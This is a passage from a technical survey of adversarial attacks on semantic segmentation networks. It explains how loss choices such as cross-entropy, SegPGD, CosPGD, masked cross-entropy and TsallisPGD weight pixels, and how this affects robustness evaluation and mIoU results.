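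$$L_{bal}(f(x)_a, y_a) = \frac{1}{N_{y_a}}\, L(f(x)_a, y_a)$$

for each pixel $a$. In the single-image example, a person pixel gets nine times the weight of a road pixel. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set, so that the attack uses no information from the test set, and they leave flipped pixels out of the loss.

The mIoU can be well below the mean class accuracy, which is its upper bound. When the attack causes road pixels to be labeled as person, 89% of the road pixels and all the person pixels are still right, so the mean class accuracy is 94%, while the mIoU is only 69%. But if an attack drives the mean class accuracy to zero, the mIoU must also be zero.

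In practice, the weights make the attack reduce mIoU more but pixel accuracy less. On an adversarially trained UPerNet for Pascal VOC at a budget of 12/255, adding them lowered mIoU under attack from 10.3% to 6.7% but raised pixel accuracy from 31.5% to 36.9%. At 4/255, the weighted loss was slightly less effective on both measures. In 15 of 18 combinations of model and budget, it gave the lowest mIoU of five individual attacks or tied for it.

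### Small objects and background

Summing over the whole test set can also conceal what happens to small objects, as in the two-image example, where an image lost all its people and the mIoU stayed above 90%. Averaging the two images' own scores, 45% and 100%, gives 72.5%. Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting this image-wise average next to the usual score. (It needs a rule for classes absent from an image, where the fraction can be 0/0.)

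Halmosi and colleagues found a large gap between the usual mIoU and the image-wise average on one of the robust models by Croce and colleagues. Under their combined attacks at 8/255 on Pascal VOC, the model's usual mIoU was 32.8%, but its image-wise average was only 13.2%. The two scores were within two points on clean images. In their examples, small birds disappear completely from the predictions under attack, while a large bird is better preserved. Halmosi and colleagues suspect that training made the model more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

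Background pixels can distort the score even more. In Pascal VOC, "background" is a class and covers 74% of the validation pixels. A network that labelled everything as background would have 74% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 3.5%. Halmosi and colleagues measured 46.2% accuracy under attack for a PSPNet trained only on attacked images, but 9.1% when background pixels were excluded.

Many evaluations exclude the background, but Croce and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to change only the other pixels. Predicting a car in an empty region is also an error. They therefore train their models with background as an additional class, which barely affects performance on the other classes. On ADE20K, accuracy on the usual 150 classes was 80.2% with the extra class and 80.4% without it, and mIoU was the same. Accuracy was 75.5% when the background was scored too, so results from the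 two conventions aren't comparable. It is probably safest to attack all the labelled pixels and report the foreground separately.

Unlabelled pixels have no true class to get wrong, so Rony and colleagues leave them out of both the attack and the score. These pixels include the outlines of objects in Pascal VOC and the "void" areas of Cityscapes.

### How much damage, or how small a perturbation

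Most attacks fix the budget and cause as much damage as they can within it. An attacker can also fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define both problems for any performance measure $h$ on which higher is better. In simplified form, they are

$$h_\epsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} h\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_\gamma(x,y) = \inf\{\epsilon : h_\epsilon(x,y) \le \gamma\},$$

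where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\gamma$ the score to which the attacker wants to push the network. The measure $h$ could be pixel accuracy, the IoU of one class or the share of a tumour that the network still finds. The threshold can also be relative, such as half the clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute the smallest perturbation or the remaining accuracy exactly for a realistic network, and an attack gives only an upper bound on each. Massena and colleagues instead compute lower bounds for networks built so that their outputs can't change faster than a known rate. On Cityscapes, their network is guaranteed to keep 81.8% pixel accuracy against any perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 1024 by 1024 colour image, changes each value by about 0.014/255, far below the limits used in most attack papers.

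An attacker can use a fixed-budget attack to find the smallest successful perturbation by repeating it in a binary search over $\epsilon$. Conversely, Halmosi and colleagues adapt a smallest-perturbation attack to a fixed budget by clipping its result to that budget.

Finding the smallest perturbation that succeeds also requires a definition of success. Rony and colleagues require 99% of the labelled pixels to be wrong, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. An attack that makes 98% of them wrong counts as a failure, however small its perturbation. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, record the share of wrong pixels along with the perturbation size, so they can also report results for lower thresholds.

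### One constraint per pixel

For a classifier, the search for the smallest perturbation has a single constraint, which is that the label must change. For segmentation, Rony and colleagues write it with one constraint per pixel:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{i,k} \ne y_i \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, the same quantity that $\epsilon$ limits elsewhere. A full-size Cityscapes image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has more than two million constraints, one per pixel. Some classifier attacks add a penalty if the label is unchanged and find the penalty's weight by binary search. That doesn't work here, because different pixels need different weights.

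Their attack, ALMA prox, first replaces each yes-or-no constraint with a number $d_i$ that has a useful gradient. It is the score of the true class minus the best score of any other class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The number is negative once the pixel has flipped, and the division makes it independent of the overall scale of the scores. The attack then minimizes

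$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_i m_i\, P(d_i, \rho_i, \mu_i)$$

while keeping the image within the valid range. $P$ is a penalty that grows as $d_i$ rises above zero, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the pixel currently counts.

The multiplier $\mu_i$ and the parameter $\rho_i$ set the strength of the penalty for each pixel. Following the augmented Lagrangian method, the attack adjusts the multipliers as it runs, gradually giving more weight to pixels that are still classified correctly and less to those already misclassified. Another factor scales all the constraints together. It rises while fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified and falls once the attack reaches 99%.

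The switches $m_i$ exclude unlabelled pixels from the start. The attack then gradually drops the hardest labelled pixels, those with the largest $d_i$, until 99% of the labelled pixels remain at the last step. Without this masking, the multipliers of a few nearly impossible pixels would keep growing, and the attack might enlarge the whole perturbation for pixels it doesn't need.

The remaining difficulty is the norm. It depends only on the largest entries of $\delta$, so ordinary gradient descent handles it poorly. ALMA prox therefore splits each iteration in two. It takes a gradient step on the penalties, then a proximal step, which looks for a nearby perturbation with a smaller maximum:

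$$\min_{p} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|p - \delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|p\|_\infty$$

The solution is to clip every entry of $\delta$ to some level $\beta$, and a quick search finds the best $\beta$. PGD also clips after each gradient step, but to a level the attacker fixed in advance. ALMA prox computes a new level at every iteration, balancing a smaller maximum against the distance from the perturbation before clipping.

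The method is slow. Rony and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations per image, which took about a day for the 500 Cityscapes validation images on their largest model.

### Measured perturbation sizes

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA prox with DAG and several adapted classifier attacks. PGD used 40 steps at each of 13 binary-search levels, which took about as much computation as ALMA prox. FMN and PDPGD are classifier attacks that already look for small perturbations. The table gives the median perturbation size on DeepLabV3+ in units of 1/255. A failed attack counts as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least about half of the images.

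| Attack | VOC, untargeted | VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
| PGD, loss based on $d_i$ | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG, larger step size | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.97 | 255 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 14.51 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The target map for Pascal VOC labeled every pixel as background, and the one for Cityscapes was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position. PGD with cross-entropy did well on the Pascal VOC target, which most pixels match before the attack begins. The same attack needed a perturbation about 200 times larger to make 99% of the pixels wrong, and on Cityscapes it usually failed at any size. Changing only the loss cut the median perturbation size on Pascal VOC from 80.1 to 7.2, so much of the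 weakness comes from cross-entropy rather than PGD's steps.

The median perturbation size can be small even when an attack fails on many images. FMN's median for untargeted attacks on Cityscapes is below 2/255, but its average is 96.6/255 because it failed on about 35% of the images. ALMA prox succeeded on every image with less than 0.55/255, reducing the network's mIoU to 2.1%. Rony and colleagues contrast this with the results of Arnab and colleagues, whose models still had an mIoU of around 50% at 1/255.

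Perturbations this small exist only in floating-point numbers. An ordinary image file stores whole pixel levels, so rounding would erase any change below 0.5/255. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces a valid 8-bit image. The perturbation sizes therefore measure how sensitive the network is, and an attacker who has to deliver an image file would need a larger perturbation.

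Croce and colleagues object that ALMA prox is much weaker on robust models. They adopted its 99% criterion and attacked 160 Pascal VOC images. On a normally trained model, ALMA prox and their own attacks performed about equally well. On an adversarially trained version, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images at 32/255. Their fixed-budget attack, with a loss that ignores flipped pixels, succeeded on all of them using 300 iterations, compared with 500 for ALMA prox. They ran ALMA prox with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap, but a tester using those defaults would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

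ALMA prox can also fail on models that are not robust. Halmosi and Jelasity tried it on two PSPNets trained on equal parts clean and attacked images, and on many images it never reached 99% wrong pixels. The older and generally weaker DAG was the most successful of their three smallest-perturbation attacks on these models. They suspect this training made the gradients misleading in a way that hampered ALMA prox more than DAG. Rony and colleagues did not have this problem with a DeepLabV3 trained by one of the same methods, where the average untargeted perturbation on Cityscapes was 1.01/255. The outcome may therefore depend on the network as well as the training. Halmosi and Jelasity ran all three attacks on every image and kept the smallest perturbation found.

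## Why the classifier's loss, summed over pixels, attacks the wrong pixels

In Rony and colleagues' comparison, PGD needed a much smaller perturbation when another loss replaced cross-entropy, because the loss affects how much each pixel contributes to the gradient that PGD follows.

### The weight of a pixel

PGD moves every input value according to the sign of a single gradient, which is a sum over all output pixels. Croce and colleagues write it as

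$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak},$$

where $u_{ak}$ is the score of class $k$ at pixel $a$. The factor $\nabla_x u_{ak}$ describes how the score responds to changes in the image, and it depends on the network. The factor $\partial L/\partial u_{ak}$ depends only on the loss and the current prediction. It sets the weight of pixel $a$ in the sum.

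If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ at a pixel, the derivative of cross-entropy is $p_y - 1$ for the true class $y$ and $p_k$ for every other class. A step that raises the loss therefore lowers the true class's score with strength $1 - p_y$ and raises each wrong class's score with strength $p_k$. The wrong classes have a total probability of $1 - p_y$ between them, which lets Croce and colleagues bound the squared length of the pixel's gradient:

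$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls. The lower bound is exact when the wrong classes share their probability evenly. The upper bound is somewhat loose, and $2(1-p_y)^2$ also works because the squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. The length is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times $1 - p_y$. A pixel that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence has a weight of about 0.01, while a pixel whose true class has almost no probability has a weight of at least 1.

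This weighting makes sense in training, where the goal is to lower the loss and the worst errors most need correcting. But an attacker raises the same loss with the same weighting, so the pixels that count most are those where the attack has already succeeded.

A classifier attack doesn't have this problem because its loss comes from a single output. If the network assigns 99.9% probability to the right label, the gradient is tiny, but the sign function still turns it into a full step. Once the label flips, the attack is over. In segmentation, the attack applies the sign function after summing over pixels, so the function removes the overall scale of the gradient but not the differences in weight between pixels.

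The summed loss favors the wrong pixels mainly in untargeted attacks, the usual choice for testing robustness. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label, so a pixel's weight is roughly one minus that label's probability and shrinks as the pixel approaches its target. This may partly explain why PGD with cross-entropy did so much better on the Pascal VOC target map of Rony and colleagues than in their untargeted test.

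### An example with two pixels

In an example with two pixels and two classes, the attack has already flipped pixel A, whose true class has probability $p_y = 0.01$. Pixel B is still correct, with $p_y = 0.90$. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the margin, the true class's score minus the other's, and a pixel flips when its margin drops below zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p_y)$, so the flipped pixel A has a weight of 0.99, about ten times B's weight of 0.10.

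Now suppose that one input value $v$ affects both pixels. Raising it by one unit lowers A's margin by 1 and raises B's margin by 2.5. The derivative of the summed loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0.99 \times 1 - 0.10 \times 2.5 = 0.74.$$

The result is positive, so PGD raises $v$. This increases the loss on pixel A, which doesn't help the attack because A is already misclassified, and it makes pixel B harder to misclassify. The table compares this step with one in the opposite direction.

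| | True-class probability at A | True-class probability at B | Summed loss | Flipped pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.900 | 4.71 | 1 |
| Raise $v$ by one unit, as PGD does | 0.004 | 0.991 | 5.61 | 1 |
| Lower $v$ by one unit | 0.027 | 0.425 | 4.48 | 2 |

Lowering $v$ leaves both pixels misclassified, because A's margin starts far enough below zero to stay negative as it rises. But lowering $v$ also lowers the summed loss, so an attack that increases the loss raises $v$ instead. PGD would lower $v$ only if $v$ affected B's margin at least 9.9 times as strongly as A's.

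If $v$ affected only pixel B, the weight of 0.10 would not matter, since the sign function would still produce a full step in the right direction. The weights are a problem only for input values that affect several pixels, but in a network with large receptive fields, nearly all of them do.

The imbalance grows as the attack proceeds. Once 90% of the pixels look like A and 10% like B, the unflipped pixels have about 1% of the total weight. The imbalance can also exist before the first step, because networks make mistakes on clean images. Suppose a network classifies 95% of the pixels correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.99 at each, and gives the true class a probability of 0.2 at the other 5%. The misclassified pixels then have about four times the total weight of the correct ones.

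A single-step experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that including these natural errors in the loss weakens the attack. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet on Pascal VOC from 76.6% to 36.8%. Leaving the already wrong pixels out of the loss reduced it further, to 30.8%. On an adversarially trained PSPNet the difference was smaller, with an mIoU of 55.3% with those pixels in the loss and 54.0% without them.

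### Pixels with opposing gradients

A and B would still conflict under equal weights, because attacking one of them requires $v$ to fall, while attacking the other works better if $v$ rises. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues described this competition between pixels, which share one perturbation but can have loss gradients that point in opposite directions. They noted that attacks on classifiers do not have this problem, because a classifier has essentially only one output.

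Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how much the gradients cancel. They treat each of $M$ output pixels as a separate task and measure a model's vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the average loss, which approximates how far a very small perturbation can raise that loss. If the pixels' gradients $r_i$ are independent, with zero mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

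$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The length therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. For half a million independent pixels, it would be about 1/700 of the single-pixel length. Real pixels are not independent, though. If every pair of gradients had a correlation of only 0.01, the length would level off at a tenth of the single-pixel value as $M$ grows.

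To test this, Mao and colleagues attacked random subsets of the output pixels of a network trained on Cityscapes, averaging over 20 samples for each subset size. As they included more pixels, the gradient's norm shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. Most of the gain came while the subsets were small. They attribute this partly to the distance between the chosen pixels, since distant pixels are less correlated than neighbours.

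Mao and colleagues overstate their analysis when they present it as a formal explanation of why segmentation is inherently more robust than classification. Their measure concerns the average loss, which can shift a lot without changing any pixel's predicted class, as the example above shows. A small gradient norm also doesn't hinder PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Competition between pixels makes a joint solution harder to find by following the summed gradient, but it did not prevent one on an undefended network, where ALMA prox succeeded on every Cityscapes image.

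The extra confidence that cross-entropy builds up at flipped pixels does have some use. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, agree that pixels which are already wrong should not keep a high weight. But they point out that the gradients of other pixels keep changing the shared perturbation, which can push a barely flipped pixel back into its correct class. Pixel A could lose some of its margin and stay misclassified only because its margin was large. Ignoring every flipped pixel can therefore undo earlier successes, and the alternative losses handle this problem in different ways.

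### A rising loss without new errors

The summed loss can rise because more pixels are misclassified or because the true class becomes less probable at pixels that are already misclassified. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few pixels can account for a large part of the sum. A pixel whose true class has a probability of one in a million adds as much to the loss as about 130 pixels whose true class has a probability of 0.9.

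Gu and colleagues tracked the loss of correct pixels and the loss of wrong pixels separately while PGD attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC. The wrong pixels accounted for most of the total, so they judge an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss. The correct pixels still contribute a little to each step, which can add up over many steps. On Cityscapes, an adversarially trained PSPNet had an mIoU of 28.8% after 10 steps of PGD, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. A tester who stopped at 10 steps, the number the old classifier rule gives for this budget, would have thought the model fairly robust.

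More steps don't always help as much. In the same experiments, the mIoU of a Pascal VOC model trained on stronger attacks fell only from 21.8% after 10 steps to 17.0% after 100. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) found that PGD also stalled on an undefended DeepLabV3. With a perturbation limit of about 8/255, PGD left the mIoU at 6.79% after 100 steps, while an attack that gives less weight to pixels whose predictions are far from the true label brought it to almost zero.

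In one example from Agnihotri and colleagues, after 40 steps of PGD the network gave most of the image a label that was right for one region, and that region stayed correct. Both problems probably contribute. The region's pixels have little weight because the network is confident about them, and any change that pushes neighbouring pixels towards the label also supports that label inside the region.

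The loss can also misdirect an attack in ways that don't involve the gradient. AutoPGD, a widely used variant of PGD, adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving, so it can count a step as progress even when no new pixels flip. Some implementations also return the perturbation with the highest loss instead of the last one. In the two-pixel example, that rule would keep the image with one flipped pixel and discard the one with two. Recording the share of flipped pixels at every step takes almost no extra computation and avoids this last error.

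### When the choice of loss changes the result

Matyasko and colleagues compared cross-entropy with five attack losses that weight the pixels differently. Every attack used AutoPGD with the same number of steps and one random start, so the differences come from the loss. The table gives the pixel accuracy that remained at three budgets, using the strongest of the five alternatives at each. PSPNet, UPerNet and Segmenter are the network designs. DDC-AT is an early form of adversarial training for segmentation, and PIR-AT, a later method by Croce and colleagues, starts from an already robust classifier.

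| Model | Budgets (in 1/255) | Accuracy under cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy under the strongest alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, undefended | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 22.1, 5.3, 3.9 | 6.5, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet, undefended | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 48.1, 23.1, 13.2 | 32.4, 4.2, 0.1 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, DDC-AT | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 72.0, 42.2, 16.2 | 62.9, 26.2, 2.7 |
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet, DDC-AT | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 72.3, 46.5, 22.7 | 67.0, 27.7, 2.3 |
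| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, PIR-AT | 4, 8, 12 | 89.0, 77.2, 53.1 | 88.7, 72.8, 30.7 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, PIR-AT | 4, 8, 12 | 57.5, 35.2, 13.2 | 55.8, 27.5, 3.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, PIR-AT | 4, 8, 12 | 57.0, 39.8, 19.8 | 55.4, 34.0, 9.1 |

Cross-entropy attacks, though weak, are usually strong enough to show that an undefended model is not robust. With ordinary PGD at the more usual budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues reduced the mIoU of undefended PSPNets to 3.4% on Pascal VOC and 0.3% on Cityscapes.

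The loss also makes little difference for the PIR-AT models at 4/255, where the gap is at most 1.7 points. This holds even on ADE20K, where these models mislabel about 30% of the pixels before any attack. The budget is so small that probably none of the losses could flip many more pixels, so weighting the pixels better would make little difference.

At 12/255 the attacks flip many more pixels in the same models, and the gap grows to 10–22 points. The weights matter most at this stage, when many pixels have already flipped and many others could still be flipped. Matyasko and colleagues also tested the weights on their own by multiplying each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a power of its true-class probability, so that flipped pixels count for less. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, this change alone lowered the remaining accuracy from 52.4% to 31.5%.

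Cross-entropy can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. At 1/255 on Pascal VOC, the DDC-AT model kept 9.5 points more accuracy than the undefended PSPNet under cross-entropy, but only 2.2 points more under the strongest alternative for each model. On Cityscapes, the advantage shrank from 12.3 points to 2.7.

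## Losses that shift the attack to pixels still predicted correctly

The modified cross-entropy losses keep PGD's steps and clipping but change how much each pixel counts in the summed gradient. In the two-pixel example, raising the input value $v$ by one unit lowers the margin of the flipped pixel A by 1 and raises the margin of the correct pixel B by 2.5. To flip B, the attack must lower $v$, which it does only if B's weight is more than 0.4 times A's. Under cross-entropy, B's weight is about 0.10 times A's, so the attack raises $v$ instead.

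Most of the losses below multiply a pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a factor that is small when the pixel is misclassified. They differ in how abruptly the factor drops and in whether a misclassified pixel keeps any weight.

### Dropping pixels from the sum

The 75% confidence cutoff of Metzen and colleagues is an early fix of this kind for targeted attacks. Suppose the target map assigns the wrong class to both pixels of the example. A is already predicted as that class with 99% confidence, so the cutoff removes it. B has only 10% confidence in that class and keeps a weight of 0.90, so $v$ falls. The cutoff changes little here because the targeted loss had already reduced A's weight to 0.01. It matters more when many pixels have reached their targets. For example, a hundred background pixels at 90% confidence have a combined weight of 10, compared with at most 1 for a single pedestrian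 pixel. The cutoff removes all hundred background pixels.

The 75% cutoff also leaves a safety margin. The attack keeps raising the target label's probability at a pixel after that label becomes the top prediction, so a small later change to the perturbation is less likely to undo the result.

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the attack by Xie and colleagues, has no such margin. Each pixel $i$ has a true label $y_i$ and a false label $y'_i$, which comes from the random permutation of the classes. At step $m$, the attack collects the active set $T_m$ of pixels that the network still labels correctly and computes

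$$r_m = \sum_{i \in T_m} \big(\nabla_x u_{i,y'_i} - \nabla_x u_{i,y_i}\big),$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the score of class $k$ at pixel $i$. It scales $r_m$ so that the largest entry is half a pixel level, adds the result to the image and determines the active set again. A pixel leaves the set as soon as any wrong class wins, even if that class is not $y'_i$, and returns if the true class wins again. The attack stops when the set is empty or after 200 steps.

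DAG uses the difference between two scores, so every active pixel has the same weight however confident the network is. In the example, B has a weight of 1 and A has none. Lowering $v$ by one unit flips B, which empties the active set and ends the attack.

DAG took 54 steps on average to reduce the mIoU of the VGG version of Long and colleagues' network to 4.1% on Pascal VOC. It took 32 steps to reduce the mIoU of a version based on the smaller AlexNet from 48.04% to 3.98%. The attack failed to converge within 200 steps on fewer than 1% of images.

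The remaining 4% mIoU probably understates the attack's success, because Xie and colleagues did not attack background pixels, to keep the implementation simple. Background is one of the 21 classes, so if its IoU stayed at 86% while the other 20 fell to zero, the mIoU would be 4.1%. DAG may therefore have flipped nearly every pixel it attacked. However, it sets no fixed limit on the total perturbation. Each step can change a pixel value by half a level, so 54 steps could in principle change it by 27 levels. The typical change was much smaller, with a root-mean-square of about 0.7 colour levels per pixel.

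### Bringing flipped pixels back gradually

Like Maag and Fischer, Gu and colleagues objected to leaving flipped pixels out for the whole attack, because ignored pixels can become correct again. Their attack, SegPGD, splits the loss between the set $C$ of correct pixels and the set $W$ of wrong ones and changes the balance over time:

$$L_{SegPGD} = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{i \in C} L_i + \frac{\lambda(t)}{N}\sum_{i \in W} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

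Here $L_i$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $i$, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is zero, so only correctly predicted pixels count. By the last step $\lambda$ is just under one half, so all pixels have almost equal weight, as in the ordinary average.

For the two-pixel example, the derivative of this loss with respect to $v$ is $0.99\lambda - 0.25(1-\lambda)$, which is negative while $\lambda$ is below 0.20. If the two pixels never changed, SegPGD would therefore lower $v$ for the first 41 steps of a 100-step run and raise it afterwards. In practice, B should be misclassified early. Once both pixels are wrong, lowering $v$ increases even plain cross-entropy, because B is closer to the boundary and responds more strongly.

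On a PSPNet trained against three-step PGD, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU on Pascal VOC to 13.9%, and 100 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 9.7%. The gap was smaller on a PSPNet trained against seven-step PGD, with 17.0% under PGD and 16.2% under SegPGD. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules for $\lambda$, which worked about as well as the linear one. Constant values worked less well, including $\lambda = 0$, which selects pixels by the same rule as DAG.

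### Using the network's confidence

SegPGD treats all correct pixels alike and all wrong pixels alike. At the first step, a pixel just on the correct side of the boundary has full weight, and one just on the wrong side has none. Agnihotri and colleagues criticise this jump because it can make the gradient fluctuate from step to step. Their attack, CosPGD, instead multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the true label, written as a vector with a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere:

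$$L_{CosPGD} = \sum_i \frac{p_{i,y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2}\, L_i$$

The factor is close to 1 for confident correct predictions and close to 0 for confident wrong ones. It is 0.010 at pixel A and 0.994 at pixel B. Multiplying these by the cross-entropy weights gives 0.010 for A and 0.099 for B, so B now counts about ten times as much as A and $v$ falls.

This calculation treats the cosine as a fixed weight, but the published formula places it inside the gradient, which, taken literally, gives a different attack. With two classes, the product of cosine and cross-entropy is largest when the true class has a probability slightly above 0.4, so the gradient would move confidently wrong pixels such as A back towards the boundary. The direction of $v$ in the example is the same in both versions, but anyone implementing the attack should check which one the code computes.

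Agnihotri and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between steps when they attacked DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC. The change stayed stable under CosPGD and grew under SegPGD. The gradient's direction, which sign-based attacks follow, also reversed less often under CosPGD. CosPGD brought the network's mIoU almost to zero in 100 steps, while SegPGD left it at 2.69%. The difference also affected how the models ranked. After three steps, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps on it gave the opposite order, as CosPGD had from the start.

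Croce and colleagues took another smooth measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the true label $e_y$, written as the same kind of vector:

$$L_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its gradient at a pixel works out as the cross-entropy gradient times

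$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{1}{p_y}\Big),$$

which shrinks to zero with $p_y$. In the example, A's weight falls to 0.023 and B's to 0.034. B now counts about 1.5 times as much as A, enough to lower $v$, although the shift is much milder than under CosPGD. Croce and colleagues note that the vanishing gradient would be a drawback in image classification, where it makes very confident wrong predictions hard to change.

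Their other loss, masked cross-entropy, returns to a hard rule:

$$L_{MCE} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\; L_{CE}$$

The bracket equals 1 while the pixel is correct and 0 otherwise, so A has no weight and B keeps its 0.10. The rule for choosing pixels is the same as in DAG, but the correct pixels have different weights. A correct pixel with 55% confidence has a weight of 0.45, and one with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01.

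### A loss with an adjustable peak

The most recent of these losses has a parameter that sets how quickly the weight falls. Matyasko and colleagues introduced TsallisPGD in May 2026, using a generalised form of cross-entropy:

$$L_q(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For smaller $q$ it has an upper limit of $1/(1-q)$, and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. This factor falls with $p_y$ while the cross-entropy gradient grows as $p_y$ falls, so the product has a peak in between. Using the lower bound on the gradient's length, Matyasko and colleagues place it at

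$$p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With two classes, the bound is exact. The peak is at 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$ and 0.33 for $q = 0.5$, and it approaches zero as $q$ goes to 1.

TsallisPGD increases $q$ linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. It first focuses on pixels that the network labels correctly and fairly confidently, and it ends with plain cross-entropy. In the two-pixel example, the loss favours lowering $v$ while $q$ is below about 0.69, which covers the first 90% of the run. SegPGD also ends close to cross-entropy, but its loss stops favouring a lower $v$ after 40% of the run.

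The table gives the weights in the example when both pixels are in their starting state. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the direction of $v$.

| Loss | Weight of A (flipped) | Weight of B (correct) | Direction of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 | up |
| DAG | 0 | 1 | down |
| SegPGD, first of 100 steps | 0 | 0.10 | down |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.49 | 0.05 | up |
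| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.099 | down |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.034 | down |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 | down |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.000001 | 0.073 | down |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 0.010 | 0.090 | down |
| Tsallis, $q = 0.5$ | 0.099 | 0.095 | down |

### Whether ignored pixels revert

Gu and colleagues found that an attack on only the correctly predicted pixels loses some of its earlier gains. Results for masked cross-entropy, which attacks only those pixels, seem to contradict this. In 11 of 18 tests by Croce and colleagues, it left the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks. However, they also warn that the mask can let pixels revert and make the attack oscillate.

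The two-pixel example shows how the step size could account for this. After $v$ falls by one unit, B's margin is 0.30 below zero. If a third pixel then pushes $v$ up with a fixed step of one unit, B returns to 90% confidence in its true class and re-enters the sum. The next step may flip B again, and the attack can keep going back and forth. With a step of a tenth of a unit, B's margin rises by only 0.25 and B stays wrong.

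Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01 with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Every step, including the last, could therefore move each pixel value by about a third of the budget. Croce and colleagues used AutoPGD, which halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image found so far. Near the end of a run, the perturbation changes too little to return pixels to the correct class, except those misclassified by the smallest margins.

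They also started with a larger budget than the test allows. The first 90 of 300 steps use twice the budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. The perturbation is clipped to the new budget at each change. The larger budgets can push pixels well past the decision boundary before the final stage begins. For almost every loss, this schedule gave lower accuracy than either 300 steps at the final budget or three restarts of 100 steps, and the improvement was especially large at 12/255.

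Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when computing the gradient. AutoPGD still measures progress with the unmasked loss, which drops when a flipped pixel is predicted correctly again. Flipped pixels therefore don't affect the direction of a step, but they do affect whether AutoPGD shortens later steps.

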